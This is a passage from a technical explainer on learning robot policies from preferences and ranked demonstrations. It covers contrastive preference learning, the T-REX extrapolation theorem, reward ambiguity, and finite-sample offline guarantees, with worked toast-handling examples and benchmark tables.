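The optimal policy therefore contains all the information in the advantage function. CPL substitutes α log π for the advantage in the regret model, with the network being trained as π:

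P(B is better than A) = logistic(α Σ_B γᵗ log π(a|s) − α Σ_A γᵗ log π(a|s)).

The loss is again cross-entropy, but it contains no reward and can be minimised without reinforcement learning. The same substitution in the Plackett-Luce formula gives a loss for a full ranking. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models, is the special case in which every segment is one step long and both segments start in the same state.

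This example compares two segments of the toast task, each two steps long, with α and γ both equal to 1. In each, the arm first slides the spatula under the toast, and the policy gives this action a probability of 0.5. In the preferred segment it then lifts slowly, with a probability of 0.4, and in the rejected one it jerks upward, with a probability of 0.1.

- The preferred segment's two probabilities multiply to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.
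- The rejected segment's multiply to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.
- The model gives the correct label a probability of 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8.
- The loss is −log 0.8, or about 0.22.

If training raises the probability of the slow lift to 0.8 and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, the loss drops to about 0.12. The slide affects both segments equally, so it cancels out.

In continuous control, π(a|s) is a probability density. Hejna and colleagues' main robot experiments used a policy that predicts one action per state with a fixed spread around it, so log π(a|s) reduces to minus the squared distance between the predicted action and the recorded one. Training moves the policy's predictions toward the actions in preferred segments and away from those in rejected segments.

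### What the theorem promises, and what finite data leave open

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy for the person's reward function if the network can represent that policy and is trained on unlimited preferences that follow the regret model. The loss reaches its minimum only when the predicted preference probabilities are correct for every possible pair of segments. Since the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, only one policy achieves this. The same constraint removes the unknown constant that causes problems in reward learning, because adding the same amount to every action's log probability would violate it.

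"Optimal" here includes the bonus for varied actions. CPL also requires knowing how much the person discounts later steps, which Hejna and colleagues admit would be difficult to find out. The theorem does not give the number of preferences needed to come within a stated distance of the optimum, so it does not guarantee a near-optimal policy from finite data.

A second result is that, with any amount of data, CPL learns a policy that is optimal for *some* reward function. This is weaker than it sounds, because the proof uses α log π itself as the reward and would apply just as well to an untrained policy.

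With finite data, many policies can reach the same minimum loss. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, where the labels compare only the first two actions and each wins half the time. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a loss of 0.69 per comparison, and so does one with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities. The second policy chooses the third action 80% of the time, even though nobody has judged that action and it could be a bad one for a robot arm to take.

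Their remedy is to multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5 and α is 1, the policy that keeps to the two recorded actions has a loss of 0.88, while the other has 1.43. Moving probability away from all the recorded actions lowers both segments' sums, but the drop in the rejected segment's sum now counts only half as much. Training therefore favours policies that stay close to the data.

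The modified loss is generally no longer lowest where the policy reproduces the true preference probabilities. The theorem covers the original loss, but the main experiments used the modified one with λ at 0.5. In most of those experiments the policy also started from behaviour cloning, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

### Tests with labels computed from an expert

The main tests of CPL used six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated arm does things like open drawers and press buttons. For each task, Hejna and colleagues recorded 2,500 attempts by a policy meant to succeed about half the time, though the actual success rates ranged from 16% to 60%. They then cut segments of 64 steps from the recordings.

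The researchers generated the comparisons without human labellers. They trained an expert policy on each task until it always succeeded, then used its value estimates to calculate each segment's regret. The *sparse* datasets had 10,000 comparisons from 20,000 segments. The *dense* datasets had only 2,500 segments, but every pair was labelled, which amounts to a full ranking.

The main baseline was P-IQL, which fits a reward function under the partial-return model and then trains a policy on the recorded data with implicit Q-learning. Hejna and colleagues describe it as equivalent to T-REX on pairwise preferences. When the policies had access to the exact state, CPL did best on five of the six tasks with sparse labels, and it did better still with dense labels. With only camera images and dense labels, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one. With images and sparse labels, the two were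 about equal on most tasks.

CPL also consistently beat policies cloned from the attempts with the highest true reward. This result is more relevant than the P-IQL comparison to whether CPL can improve on the demonstrations, because it shows that CPL did more than find and copy the best attempts.

When trained on images, CPL used 2.1 million parameters and took 10.2 hours on one graphics card, compared with 9.6 million parameters and 16.5 hours for P-IQL. P-IQL is larger and slower because it has to learn a reward function and two value functions as well as a policy.

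However, the labels followed the same model of preference that CPL assumes. Hejna and colleagues argue that these labels should also help P-IQL, because it then learns a reward close to the advantage, which shows the best action without looking ahead. That is fair, but both methods still depended on unusually good labels. These were hard to calculate even with a perfect expert, because several ways of estimating the advantage that agree in theory gave different results in practice. The reported success rates are also the peaks of averaged learning curves, so achieving them requires knowing when to stop training.

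### Tests with human preferences

Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL on human preferences about recordings of simulated walking and hopping robots from the D4RL benchmark. The "medium-expert" datasets mix mediocre and expert behaviour, and the "medium-replay" datasets contain the behaviour recorded while a policy was trained to a mediocre level. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance. The Preference Transformer in the table learns a reward with a larger network, then uses the same reinforcement learning algorithm as P-IQL.

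| Dataset | Human preferences | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly best on one dataset and clearly worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the Walker replay labels may not follow the regret model, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. This conjecture is plausible. If it is right, other human labels may have the same problem, since a person who works through hundreds of comparisons may well settle on a rule.

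These runs also needed another model. Because there were so few labels, the researchers first trained a network to predict which of two segments the person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs for CPL. The network compares whole segments, so it does not supply a reward for each state. But its predictions still replace the person's judgments, and any errors in them end up in CPL's training data.

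### When the labels are noisier or fewer

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, repeated the Meta-World comparison on the same six tasks. They used the recordings Hejna's group had released and added mixed datasets from policies with success rates of 20% and 50%. They also skipped a step that had made the expert's value estimates more accurate on the recorded data, so their labels may be noisier. The table shows average success rates over the six tasks, calculated from their results, including those for PPL, their own method.

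| Recordings and labels | Cloning the preferred segments | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, dense | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
| One policy, sparse | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Mixed policies, dense | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Mixed policies, sparse | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

CPL did worse than P-IQL in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, and worse than cloning the preferred segments in 21. Cho and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but P-IQL was not theirs, and it learned from the same labels as CPL. The most likely explanation is that CPL is more sensitive to label errors than P-IQL, which would be a serious weakness in a method meant for human judgments.

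Cho and colleagues blame a flaw in the preference model. The advantage assumes that the robot acts optimally after each action, but the recorded robot kept following its own, often suboptimal, policy. They define regret as V\*(s) − Q^π(s, a), where Q^π is the expected return if the robot takes action a and then continues with the policy π that made the recording. CPL treats every recording as if an optimal policy had made it, so it can misattribute the effects of a suboptimal policy to chance in the environment.

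PPL corrects for this by adding a term that depends on how far the recorded policy is from the one being trained. It beat P-IQL in 14 of the 24 combinations, with about 6% of the parameters, though it did worse on the door-opening task every time. PPL needs to know which policy produced each segment. When that is unknown, it can treat the recorded actions as the only ones the policy would have taken. This reduced performance slightly when all the recordings came from one policy, but much more when they came from several. Nobody can write down a person's policy, so human demonstrations would require this approximation, and demonstrations by a group of people are closer to the case with several policies.

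The evidence on very small numbers of labels is mixed. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave each method ten labelled pairs. On four locomotion datasets, CPL averaged 26.8 and P-IQL averaged 65.3. On four Meta-World tasks, CPL did better, with a success rate of 42.4% compared with 31.0% for P-IQL. Two other methods without a reward model also beat P-IQL on Meta-World and lost to it on locomotion.

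Luu and colleagues conclude that explicit reward models are more robust when labels are scarce. Their Meta-World results for P-IQL do not support this, but the results for more elaborate reward-learning methods do. Listwise reward estimation, which builds ranked lists from the feedback, averaged 83.2 on locomotion and 64.0% on Meta-World. One clear advantage of a reward model is that it can also score the unlabelled recordings, as in TROFI. CPL's preference loss uses only labelled segments, unless another model supplies extra labels, as in the human tests.

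### Extending the direct approach

A preference between two segments does not show whether either was safe. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) therefore adds a safe or unsafe label to each segment. Its method, PreSa, minimises the CPL loss subject to a constraint that the policy favour the actions in safe segments and avoid those in unsafe ones. On four simulated tasks with rolling balls and drones, PreSa had an average safety cost of 0.29, where anything below 1 counts as safe. A method that learned separate models of reward and cost averaged 1.71, but it earned a higher average reward than PreSa, 0.53 against 0.28.

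In a test with human labels on simulated driving, people judged 85% of PreSa's behaviour safe, compared with 77% for CPL trained on overall preferences and 63% for the method with reward and cost models. Gong and colleagues evaluated only ten trajectories per method across three training runs, so the gap between PreSa and CPL could easily be due to chance.

Other researchers have kept the direct approach but changed the source of the labels or the type of policy. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses CPL with preferences from a vision-language model instead of a person. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) applies direct preference optimisation to diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. The paper justifies this choice by arguing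 that reward modelling and reinforcement learning limit how well preference methods scale in robotics.

*RoDiF* (2026) also trains diffusion policies with a direct preference loss. Because labelling individual actions is laborious, it takes one label for a whole trajectory and assumes that each step of the preferred trajectory is probably better than the other trajectory's step at the same time. T-REX has the same labelling problem, but it is worse here because the comparison is between single steps.

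## When can the robot do better than every demonstration it saw?

A reward model fitted to poor attempts can help a robot outperform them if the model *extrapolates*, meaning it correctly ranks attempts that are better than any it was trained on.

Suppose again that the four toast attempts took 60, 50, 40 and 30 seconds, from worst to best, and that a 15-second attempt really would be better still. A network that can see the clock might learn any of these three reward functions:

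| Learned reward | 60 s | 50 s | 40 s | 30 s | 15 s (not seen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 1 for every second | −60 | −50 | −40 | −30 | −15 |
| The same, but treats anything under 30 seconds as 30 | −60 | −50 | −40 | −30 | −30 |
| Subtracts 1 for every second away from 25 | −35 | −25 | −15 | −5 | −10 |

All three reward models rank the demonstrations correctly, and they have the same training loss because the scores of neighbouring demonstrations differ by 10 in every row. Under the first, the robot keeps trying to go faster. Under the second, it gains nothing by going below 30 seconds. Under the third, it settles at 25 seconds, which beats every demonstration even though the model wrongly scores 30 seconds above 15. The robot can therefore outperform the demonstrations even if the reward model makes some mistakes beyond them, provided that the attempts the model scores highest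 really are better.

In the T-REX experiments by Brown and colleagues, the learned reward extrapolated accurately on five Atari games, and the trained policy beat the best demonstration on all five. On Hero, the reward extrapolated poorly and the policy scored 0, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235. The reward also extrapolated poorly on Q\*bert, but the policy scored 32,346 against 800 for the best demonstration. It had found a repeatable way to earn points by getting an enemy to jump off the edge of the board, which no demonstration contained.

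### A sufficient condition for improvement

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) gives a sufficient condition for extrapolation to work. The T-REX paper, published earlier that year, offered no theory of when extrapolation works.

Let R\* be the true reward and R̂ the learned one. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, R̂(s) = w · φ(s), and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The features can be complicated, such as the outputs of a neural network's last hidden layer. Let π\* be the best policy under the true reward, π̂ the trained policy, and J(π|R\*) the expected true return of a policy π. J(D|R\*) is the average true return of the demonstrations. The trained policy is certain to beat that average if

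J(π\*|R\*) − J(D|R\*) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ).

The left-hand side is the demonstrator's shortfall, or how far the average demonstration falls below the best achievable return. On the right, ‖ε‖∞ is the largest difference between the true and learned rewards in any state, and γ is the discount factor. The term ε_Φ measures how differently the trained and optimal policies behave. Each policy has a discounted total over time for each feature, and ε_Φ is the largest gap between the two policies' totals for any one feature.

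The proof compares the trained policy with the optimal one:

1. Split each policy's true return into its learned return and the discounted sum of the reward errors along its path.
2. The learned returns of the two policies differ by at most ε_Φ, because the absolute weights add up to at most 1.
3. The errors along either path add up to at most ‖ε‖∞(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ). In the worst case the learned reward underrates the optimal policy by this amount and overrates the trained policy by the same amount, which is where the 2 comes from.
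4. The trained policy therefore falls short of the optimum by at most the right-hand side. If the demonstrations fall short by more, the trained policy is better.

(The last line of the printed proof has a minus sign before the reward-error term. The steps above it support the plus sign in the theorem.)

ε_Φ compares the trained policy with the truly optimal one, so it can be large even when the reinforcement learning algorithm works perfectly on a wrong reward. Brown and colleagues treat it as something that a good algorithm can keep small once the reward is right. Step 2 needs only the amount by which the trained policy's return under the learned reward falls below the optimal policy's. If reinforcement learning has found the best policy for the learned reward, that amount cannot be positive, and only the reward-error term remains.

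#### A worked case

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest reward error of 0.01, the last term is 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. If every step earns between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so 2 is a small loss. Suppose the best policy earns 80 and ε_Φ is 3. The trained policy earns at least 75, so it is certain to beat demonstrations that average 70. If the demonstrations average 78, the robot may still improve on them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

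The same error is much more serious when rewards are rare. If the true reward is 1 when the toast lands on the plate and 0 at every other moment, no policy can earn more than 1. The demonstrator's shortfall is then at most 1, which is less than 2, so the theorem cannot guarantee an improvement even over a demonstrator who drops the toast every time. For a guarantee, the reward error would have to be below 0.005 in every state.

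Some of this pessimism is avoidable. Rankings do not determine the scale of the reward, so we can fairly rescale the learned reward to fit the true one as closely as possible before measuring the error. However, the last term grows without bound as the discount factor approaches 1, and Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that T-REX trains its reward on undiscounted returns.

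#### The average demonstration and the best one

The guarantee concerns the average demonstration. In the earlier toast example, the best policy earns 95 and the four demonstrations earn 10, 20, 30 and 40. Their average is 25, so the shortfall is 70. If the right-hand side of the condition is 60, the trained policy is certain to earn at least 35. That minimum is above the average but below the 40 earned by the best demonstration.

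Brown and colleagues define beating the best demonstration as a separate goal, but their theorem does not cover it. The same proof would work with the best demonstration's return in place of the average. In this example the shortfall would be 55, so the total error would need to be below 55 instead of 70. The stronger goal can be impossible if one demonstration went unusually well by luck, because its return may be higher than even the optimal policy earns on average.

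For a given reward error, worse demonstrations make the condition easier to satisfy because they leave more room for improvement. But they probably also increase the reward error, because good behaviour is then further from anything in the training data. The theorem does not establish which effect is stronger. Its proof does not use rankings, so it applies to a learned reward from any source. Relating the reward error to the number of rankings requires a separate finite-sample guarantee.

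### How rankings narrow the set of possible rewards

The case for rankings rests on a separate argument, that they rule out wrong rewards consistent with an expert's behaviour. This argument goes back to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*. Castro, Li and Zhang wrote the paper in 2011, but Castro posted it only in 2019, after Daniel Brown, one of the T-REX researchers, asked how to cite one of its propositions.

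The proposition uses a single decision with three actions. In the toast task, these could be putting the toast on the plate, leaving it on the tray, and dropping it on the floor. An expert always chooses the plate. A reward of 1 for the plate and 0 for the other two makes the expert's choice optimal, but it treats the tray and the floor as equally bad. This doesn't matter while the plate is available, but if someone takes it away, the robot has no reason to prefer the tray to the floor. Brown and colleagues add that ranking the plate above the tray and the tray above the floor rules out this reward.

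Castro and colleagues illustrated the point on a 16-by-16 grid where even rows earned more than odd rows but the optimal policy did not reveal this. Their method looks for reward weights that separate the ranks of demonstrators by the widest possible margins. Given four ranks of policies, it recovered the preference for even rows, and its policies did at least 20% better than those from a standard inverse reinforcement learning method. The test favoured their method because the lower-ranked policies differed in how they used odd and even rows, so the ranking contained exactly the information that the expert's behaviour lacked.

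Brown and colleagues generalise this with a measure of *reward ambiguity*. If Φ_A and Φ_B are the discounted feature totals of two trajectories, a preference for B over A requires

w · (Φ_B − Φ_A) > 0.

This constraint cuts the space of possible weights in two and removes one side. The ambiguity is the volume of the set of weight vectors, of length at most 1, that satisfy every constraint so far. Brown and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowing which policy is optimal, because the ranking includes every comparison between the optimal policy and another one, as well as all the other comparisons.

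The proposition does not show that ranking poor attempts is more informative than watching one expert, because a person with a dozen poor demonstrations has no comparisons with the optimal policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) also proves that observing worse demonstrators can greatly reduce ambiguity, but it too assumes access to an optimal expert.

### Seven comparisons, in theory

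Brown and colleagues also calculate how quickly the ambiguity shrinks. To reduce it by x%, they conclude that it is enough to have

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

random constraints. For a 99% reduction, k is log₂ 100, or about 6.6, so seven comparisons should be enough. Each one halves the set of wrong rewards, and seven halvings leave 1/128, or 0.8%.

The halving assumes that wrong rewards are spread evenly across the possible constraints, which is a simplification. A wrong reward that resembles the true one agrees with it on most comparisons, so it is hard to remove. With two features, a weighting at an angle of θ degrees to the true one disagrees with it on a fraction θ/180 of random comparisons. Averaged over all angles, k comparisons leave 1/(k + 1) of the original area, so seven comparisons leave 12.5%, and a 99% reduction takes 99. With three features, seven comparisons leave about 6%.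 With many features, most wrong weightings are nearly at right angles to the true one, so each early comparison does remove about half of those remaining. Later comparisons remove a smaller share because the remaining rewards are more like the true one.

Comparisons between real demonstrations are not random either. Suppose the four toast attempts took 60, 50, 40 and 30 seconds and left 6, 5, 4 and 3 crumbs. Each attempt was 10 seconds faster and left one crumb fewer than the one ranked below it, so all six pairs impose the same constraint on the weights for time and crumbs, and half of the ambiguity remains. A reward that subtracts 1 per second and adds 5 per crumb ranks the attempts correctly, with returns of −30, −25, −20 and −15, but a robot trained on it might well learn to scatter crumbs.

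Even when demonstrations vary more, many of their comparisons are redundant. In a ranking of twelve, the 55 non-neighbouring pairs rule out nothing further, because the 11 neighbouring pairs already imply them. Some of those 11 will be nearly redundant too. With two features, a second constraint at 10 degrees to the first only reduces the remaining area from 50% to 47%.

Kim and colleagues prove a corresponding result for their method, which uses an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum. A new demonstrator narrows the set of rewards only if, under some reward still in the set, that demonstrator's shortfall exceeds its limit. A new ranking narrows it only if some remaining reward implies a different order.

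Redundant comparisons can also do harm, because the T-REX loss counts each one as further evidence. Kim and colleagues' paper gives a worst-case example with three actions, of which only the first is worth anything. One demonstrator always takes the first action, two identical ones almost always take the second, and one always takes the third. The three comparisons in the data correctly rank each of the other demonstrators above the last one. If rewards cannot be negative and must add up to 1, the best fit gives the entire reward to the second action, because two of the three comparisons favour it. If the identical demonstrators take the first action 1% of the time, the loss is 1.33 for this wrong reward and 1.69 for the true one.

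The example leaves out the comparisons between the best demonstrator and the two identical ones, which a full ranking would include. Adding them makes the true reward the best fit again. The example therefore gives more reason to worry about scattered pairwise labels than about complete rankings.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample random constraints in practice. They instead use D-REX, an algorithm that adds different amounts of noise to a cloned policy to generate a wide variety of ranked attempts.

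Greatly reducing ambiguity does not guarantee a good policy, because volume does not distinguish harmless differences from harmful ones. Halving every weight does not change which policy is best, but a small change in the weight on crumbs might. Skalse and colleagues therefore analyse ambiguity by its effect on the task for which the reward will be used.

### Checking whether a learned reward extrapolates

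According to the theorem, a robot may fail to improve on its demonstrations because they are already close to optimal, because reinforcement learning did not find a good policy, or because the learned reward is wrong. This helps in deciding what to fix, but nobody can use the condition to certify that a particular robot will do better than its demonstrations, because the terms depend on unknown quantities. The reward error and the demonstrator's shortfall depend on the true reward, and ε_Φ depends on the optimal policy.

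A reward network can rank every training demonstration correctly and still have an arbitrarily large reward error. For example, it could rank all four toast attempts correctly but give a reward of 100 for pressing the toast against the camera, which no demonstration contains. The proof shows that the reward errors that affect the result are those in states that the optimal policy or the trained policy visits, and poor demonstrations may contain few states of either kind.

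The usual check is to plot the learned return of many trajectories against their true return, including trajectories much better than the demonstrations. For their 2019 tests of D-REX, Brown and colleagues obtained these better trajectories by training other policies for longer on the true reward. They also rescaled the learned returns to the same range as the true ones. If the points keep rising beyond the best demonstration, the learned reward extrapolates. If they level off, the learned reward gives the policy no reason to improve further, and if they fall, it favours worse behaviour. A high correlation over the whole plot can be misleading, because a model may separate terrible attempts from mediocre ones but fail to rank good ones correctly.

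The plots helped explain the T-REX results on simulated robots. The correlation was strong for two of the robots, and their policies beat the demonstrations. It was weaker for a four-legged robot called Ant, whose policy did worse than the demonstrator in one of two tests.

Even a good plot is incomplete evidence, because the extra trajectories come from policies trained on the true reward and so show sensible behaviour at various levels of skill. A policy trained on the learned reward may behave in stranger ways that no point on the plot represents, such as the camera trick. In the PAIL experiments, Cao and colleagues found that a learned reward matched the true one less closely on a robot's practice data than on the demonstrations.

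The plot also requires a true reward and trajectories better than the demonstrations, which is realistic only in a simulator. For a physical robot, one can instead leave the best few demonstrations out of training and check whether the model ranks them above the rest. This tests the model only slightly beyond its training data, and it withholds the most valuable demonstrations from training. Alternatively, a person can compare the trained policy's attempts with the best demonstration. This shows directly whether the robot has improved on the demonstrations, but only after it has carried out whatever behaviour the learned reward encouraged.

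Either check applies only to the setting where it was done. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) reports that rewards learned from demonstrations often fail in new environments because they depend on accidental patterns in the training data. A reward that works with one plate and one tray may need checking again when the kitchen changes.

Brown proposes a statistical safeguard in the 2020 dissertation. The method samples many rewards consistent with the rankings, rather than fitting just one, and estimates how badly a policy might perform under them. This can expose disagreement among rewards that fit the data equally well, such as those that penalise crumbs and those that favour them. However, the bounds hold only if the preferences are accurate and the network has learned the right features. Brown describes detecting inadequate features as a hard problem with very few proposed solutions.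 If the features contain no information about crumbs, every sampled reward will ignore crumbs, and the estimate will not reveal the problem.

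## When is near-optimal performance guaranteed?

A *finite-sample guarantee* is a theorem about how many comparisons are enough to train a near-optimal policy. It usually has the form: with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε,

where π\* is the best policy, π̂ is the trained one and ε is the largest acceptable shortfall. In the toast example, where the best policy earns 95, setting ε to 5 and δ to 0.05 means that the trained policy earns at least 90 in at least 95% of repetitions. A repetition here covers the whole process of recording, labelling and training, since any of these can go wrong by bad luck. Neither the CPL theorem nor the extrapolation theorem gives a guarantee of this kind.

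Many of these guarantees are for *online* learning, in which the robot practises and asks for comparisons as it goes. Ranked demonstrations are closer to *offline* learning, in which the recordings exist before training starts. Offline guarantees usually depend on five premises:

- People's choices follow the assumed model, usually Bradley-Terry with summed rewards, and the labelled pairs are independent of each other.
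- The reward model can represent the true reward function, which theorists call *realisability*, and returns have a known upper limit.
- The recordings cover the trajectories that a good policy would produce.
- The *dynamics*, meaning how the robot and its surroundings respond to each action, are known or can be learned from the recordings.
- The computer solves the algorithm's optimisation problems, or comes within a known margin of doing so.

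Much of the offline theory is about the coverage premise, which is also the hardest to state.

### Choosing the policy with the best worst case

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a guarantee for a method called FREEHAND:

1. Fit a reward function to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss.
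2. Keep every reward function in the class that fits the comparisons nearly as well.
3. Score each policy by its lowest gain over a reference set of trajectories under any of the kept reward functions, and choose the policy with the highest score.

Step 3 is called *pessimism*. In the earlier example of four toast attempts, the faster ones also left fewer crumbs. A reward that subtracts 1 per second and adds 5 per crumb ranks them correctly, and so does one that subtracts 5 per crumb instead. If step 2 keeps both rewards, and the reference is the best attempt (30 seconds and 3 crumbs), three possible policies score as follows.

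| Policy | Gain if crumbs are good | Gain if crumbs are bad | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds, 20 crumbs | +85 | −85 | −85 |
| 20 seconds, 3 crumbs | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| 20 seconds, 1 crumb | 0 | +20 | 0 |

FREEHAND chooses the second policy. This choice avoids scattering crumbs but misses the cleaner third policy, because the recordings do not show that fewer crumbs are better.

The reference is necessary because comparisons only provide information about differences between returns. Without it, the returns under a kept reward function could all be 1,000 lower, which would make the worst case meaningless. Repeating the reference behaviour has a gain of 0 under every reward function, so the chosen policy's worst case is at least 0. If the true reward is among the kept ones, the robot does at least as well as the reference. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the recordings as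 the reference, which guarantees that the robot at least matches their average.

### The bound and what it costs

If the dynamics are known, FREEHAND's shortfall is at most

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ √(c · C² · κ² · log(M/δ) / N),

where N is the number of labelled pairs, c is a fixed constant, and M is roughly the number of distinguishable reward functions in the class. C measures coverage, and κ measures how hard it is to infer returns from choices. The proof explains why each term is there:

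1. The true reward fits the labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one, so step 2 keeps it with high probability. A larger class has more chances to fit the labels by luck, which is the source of log(M/δ).
2. Every kept reward predicts nearly the same choices as the true one on the recorded pairs, with a squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N.
3. κ converts errors in the predicted choices into errors in return differences.
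4. C converts errors on the recorded pairs into errors on the trajectories of π\*. Errors elsewhere do less damage, because pessimism stops a policy from winning merely because one reward function overrates it.

Halving ε takes four times as many comparisons. The number of candidate reward functions, M, matters less, since going from a thousand to a million only doubles log M. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, log M is roughly proportional to d.

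κ can be enormous. Under the Bradley-Terry model it is about 5 if returns differ by at most 1, about 150 if they differ by at most 5, and about 22,000 if they differ by at most 10. When two attempts differ by 10, a person picks the worse one only once in about 22,000 comparisons, so the labels hardly show whether the difference is 10 or 12. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, describe this exponential cost as a basic feature of the Bradley-Terry model rather than a weakness of the proofs.

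Learning may need fewer comparisons when people compare single actions. Zhan and colleagues also analyse a setting where people compare two actions in the same state by their optimal advantage, much as in the regret model. κ then depends on the largest advantage, which is often far smaller than the largest return. If the best action always beats the others by a clear margin, the number of comparisons grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². But this bound also grows with the number of available actions, so it is infinite in continuous control.

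When the dynamics are unknown, FREEHAND keeps every dynamics model that fits the recordings and takes the worst case over those too. The bound then has another term, which also shrinks as 1/√N.

### Twenty right choices in a row

A *concentrability coefficient* measures how well the recordings cover the target policy's behaviour. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy produces a given step, or a given whole trajectory in some versions, and how often the recordings contain it.

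Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions at each, past actions do not affect later states, and the recorded policy picks the right action with probability 1/2 at each step. The best policy always takes the right action, so the per-step coefficient is 1/(1/2) = 2. The recorded policy gets all 20 right with probability 1/2²⁰, so the trajectory coefficient is 2²⁰, or about a million. Among 1,000 recordings, about 500 show the right action at any given step, but the chance that at least one recording gets all 20 right is only about 0.1%.

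FREEHAND defines C relative to the reward class. Each candidate reward function has an average error when comparing the target policy with the reference, and a root-mean-square error on the recorded pairs. C is the largest ratio of the first error to the second over all candidates. If the recordings serve as the reference, C² is at most the trajectory coefficient, and it can be much smaller.

In the 20-step example, suppose the return is a sum of 20 unknown amounts, one for each right action. The definition then gives C² = 10, because the recordings contain plenty of information about each amount separately. If the class also allows a bonus that the robot earns only for getting all 20 right, C² rises to about 524,000, because partial success would not reveal that bonus.

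Even with C² at 10, the guarantee requires many comparisons. Suppose each right action is worth 0.25, so the best return is 5, and we want to come within 0.5 of it with 95% probability. With 1,000 candidate reward functions and the unknown constant c set to 1, the bound is about 9 million comparisons. Most of that number is due to κ, which allows for pairs whose returns differ by 5. Typical pairs in this example differ by less than 1, and using κ for a difference of 1 would reduce the number to about 10,000. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding what makes a problem hard than for planning how many labels to collect.

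### Why step-by-step coverage can fail

In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the recordings include a reward for every step, per-step coverage is generally enough. Zhan and colleagues proved that it is not always enough for learning from trajectory comparisons, even if the true return is a sum of step rewards.

Their counterexample can be restated with the toast task. The arm carries the toast slowly or quickly, then sets it down slowly or quickly. Half the recordings are slow then quick, and the other half are quick then slow. The true reward is either 1 for each slow movement or 1 for each quick movement. Every recording has a return of 1 under both rewards, so people choose at random and their labels don't show which reward is true. The best policy is slow-slow under the first reward and quick-quick under the second, with a return of 2 in each case. Whatever the robot does,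 its shortfalls in the two cases add up to at least 2, so it falls short by at least 1 in one of them.

More labels do not help, although the per-step coefficient is only 2. The trajectory coefficient is infinite because nobody recorded slow-slow or quick-quick. FREEHAND's C is also infinite, because the two rewards match on all recorded pairs but have different best policies. A second lower bound shows that the shortfall can be as large as a constant times √((C_tr − 1)/N), where C_tr is the trajectory coefficient. Its hard case uses a reward for the whole trajectory that need not be a sum over steps, like the bonus for 20 right actions.

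In the counterexample, the second movement is always the opposite of the first, so a policy that looks only at the current state could not have produced these recordings unless the state reveals how the arm carried the toast. If the policy had chosen each speed independently, a quarter of the recordings would be slow-slow and a quarter quick-quick. The returns of these two kinds would differ by 2, so people would prefer the better kind 88% of the time, and the labels would soon reveal the true reward.

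Jia and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a general theorem. Suppose a wrong reward overrates some pick-ups and underrates the placements that follow, so that its errors cancel in every recording. If one memoryless policy made the recordings, any pick-up that leads to a given state can be followed by any placement that starts there, so errors that cancel in one combination show up in another. Per-step coverage is therefore enough, although the guarantee weakens by a factor that grows with a power of the number of steps, H, instead of exponentially. For a per-step coefficient of 2 and 100 steps, their key factor H³ × 2 is 2 million, whereas the trajectory coefficient is about 10³⁰.

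Real demonstrations can easily violate the single-policy assumption. One person might always carry an object slowly and set it down quickly, while another does the reverse. Each follows a memoryless policy if the state includes the time, but pooling their recordings recreates the counterexample. Ranked demonstrations usually come from several people or stages of training because a ranking needs attempts of different quality.

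### Continuous actions

With continuous actions, even per-step coverage fails when the optimal policy is deterministic. If the recorded policy draws a joint velocity from a smooth distribution, it has zero probability of picking exactly the optimal velocity, so the coefficient is infinite. The theorem of Jia and colleagues does not help here, because the coefficient it substitutes is also infinite.

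One remedy is to aim for a slightly noisy target policy, as FREEHAND's bound allows. If the recorded velocities are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the target stays within 0.05 of the optimum, the ratio is 20 for one joint at one step. For an arm with seven joints that move independently, it is 20⁷, or about 1.3 billion, even at one step. The noisy target also earns less reward than the optimum, and this shortfall counts towards ε.

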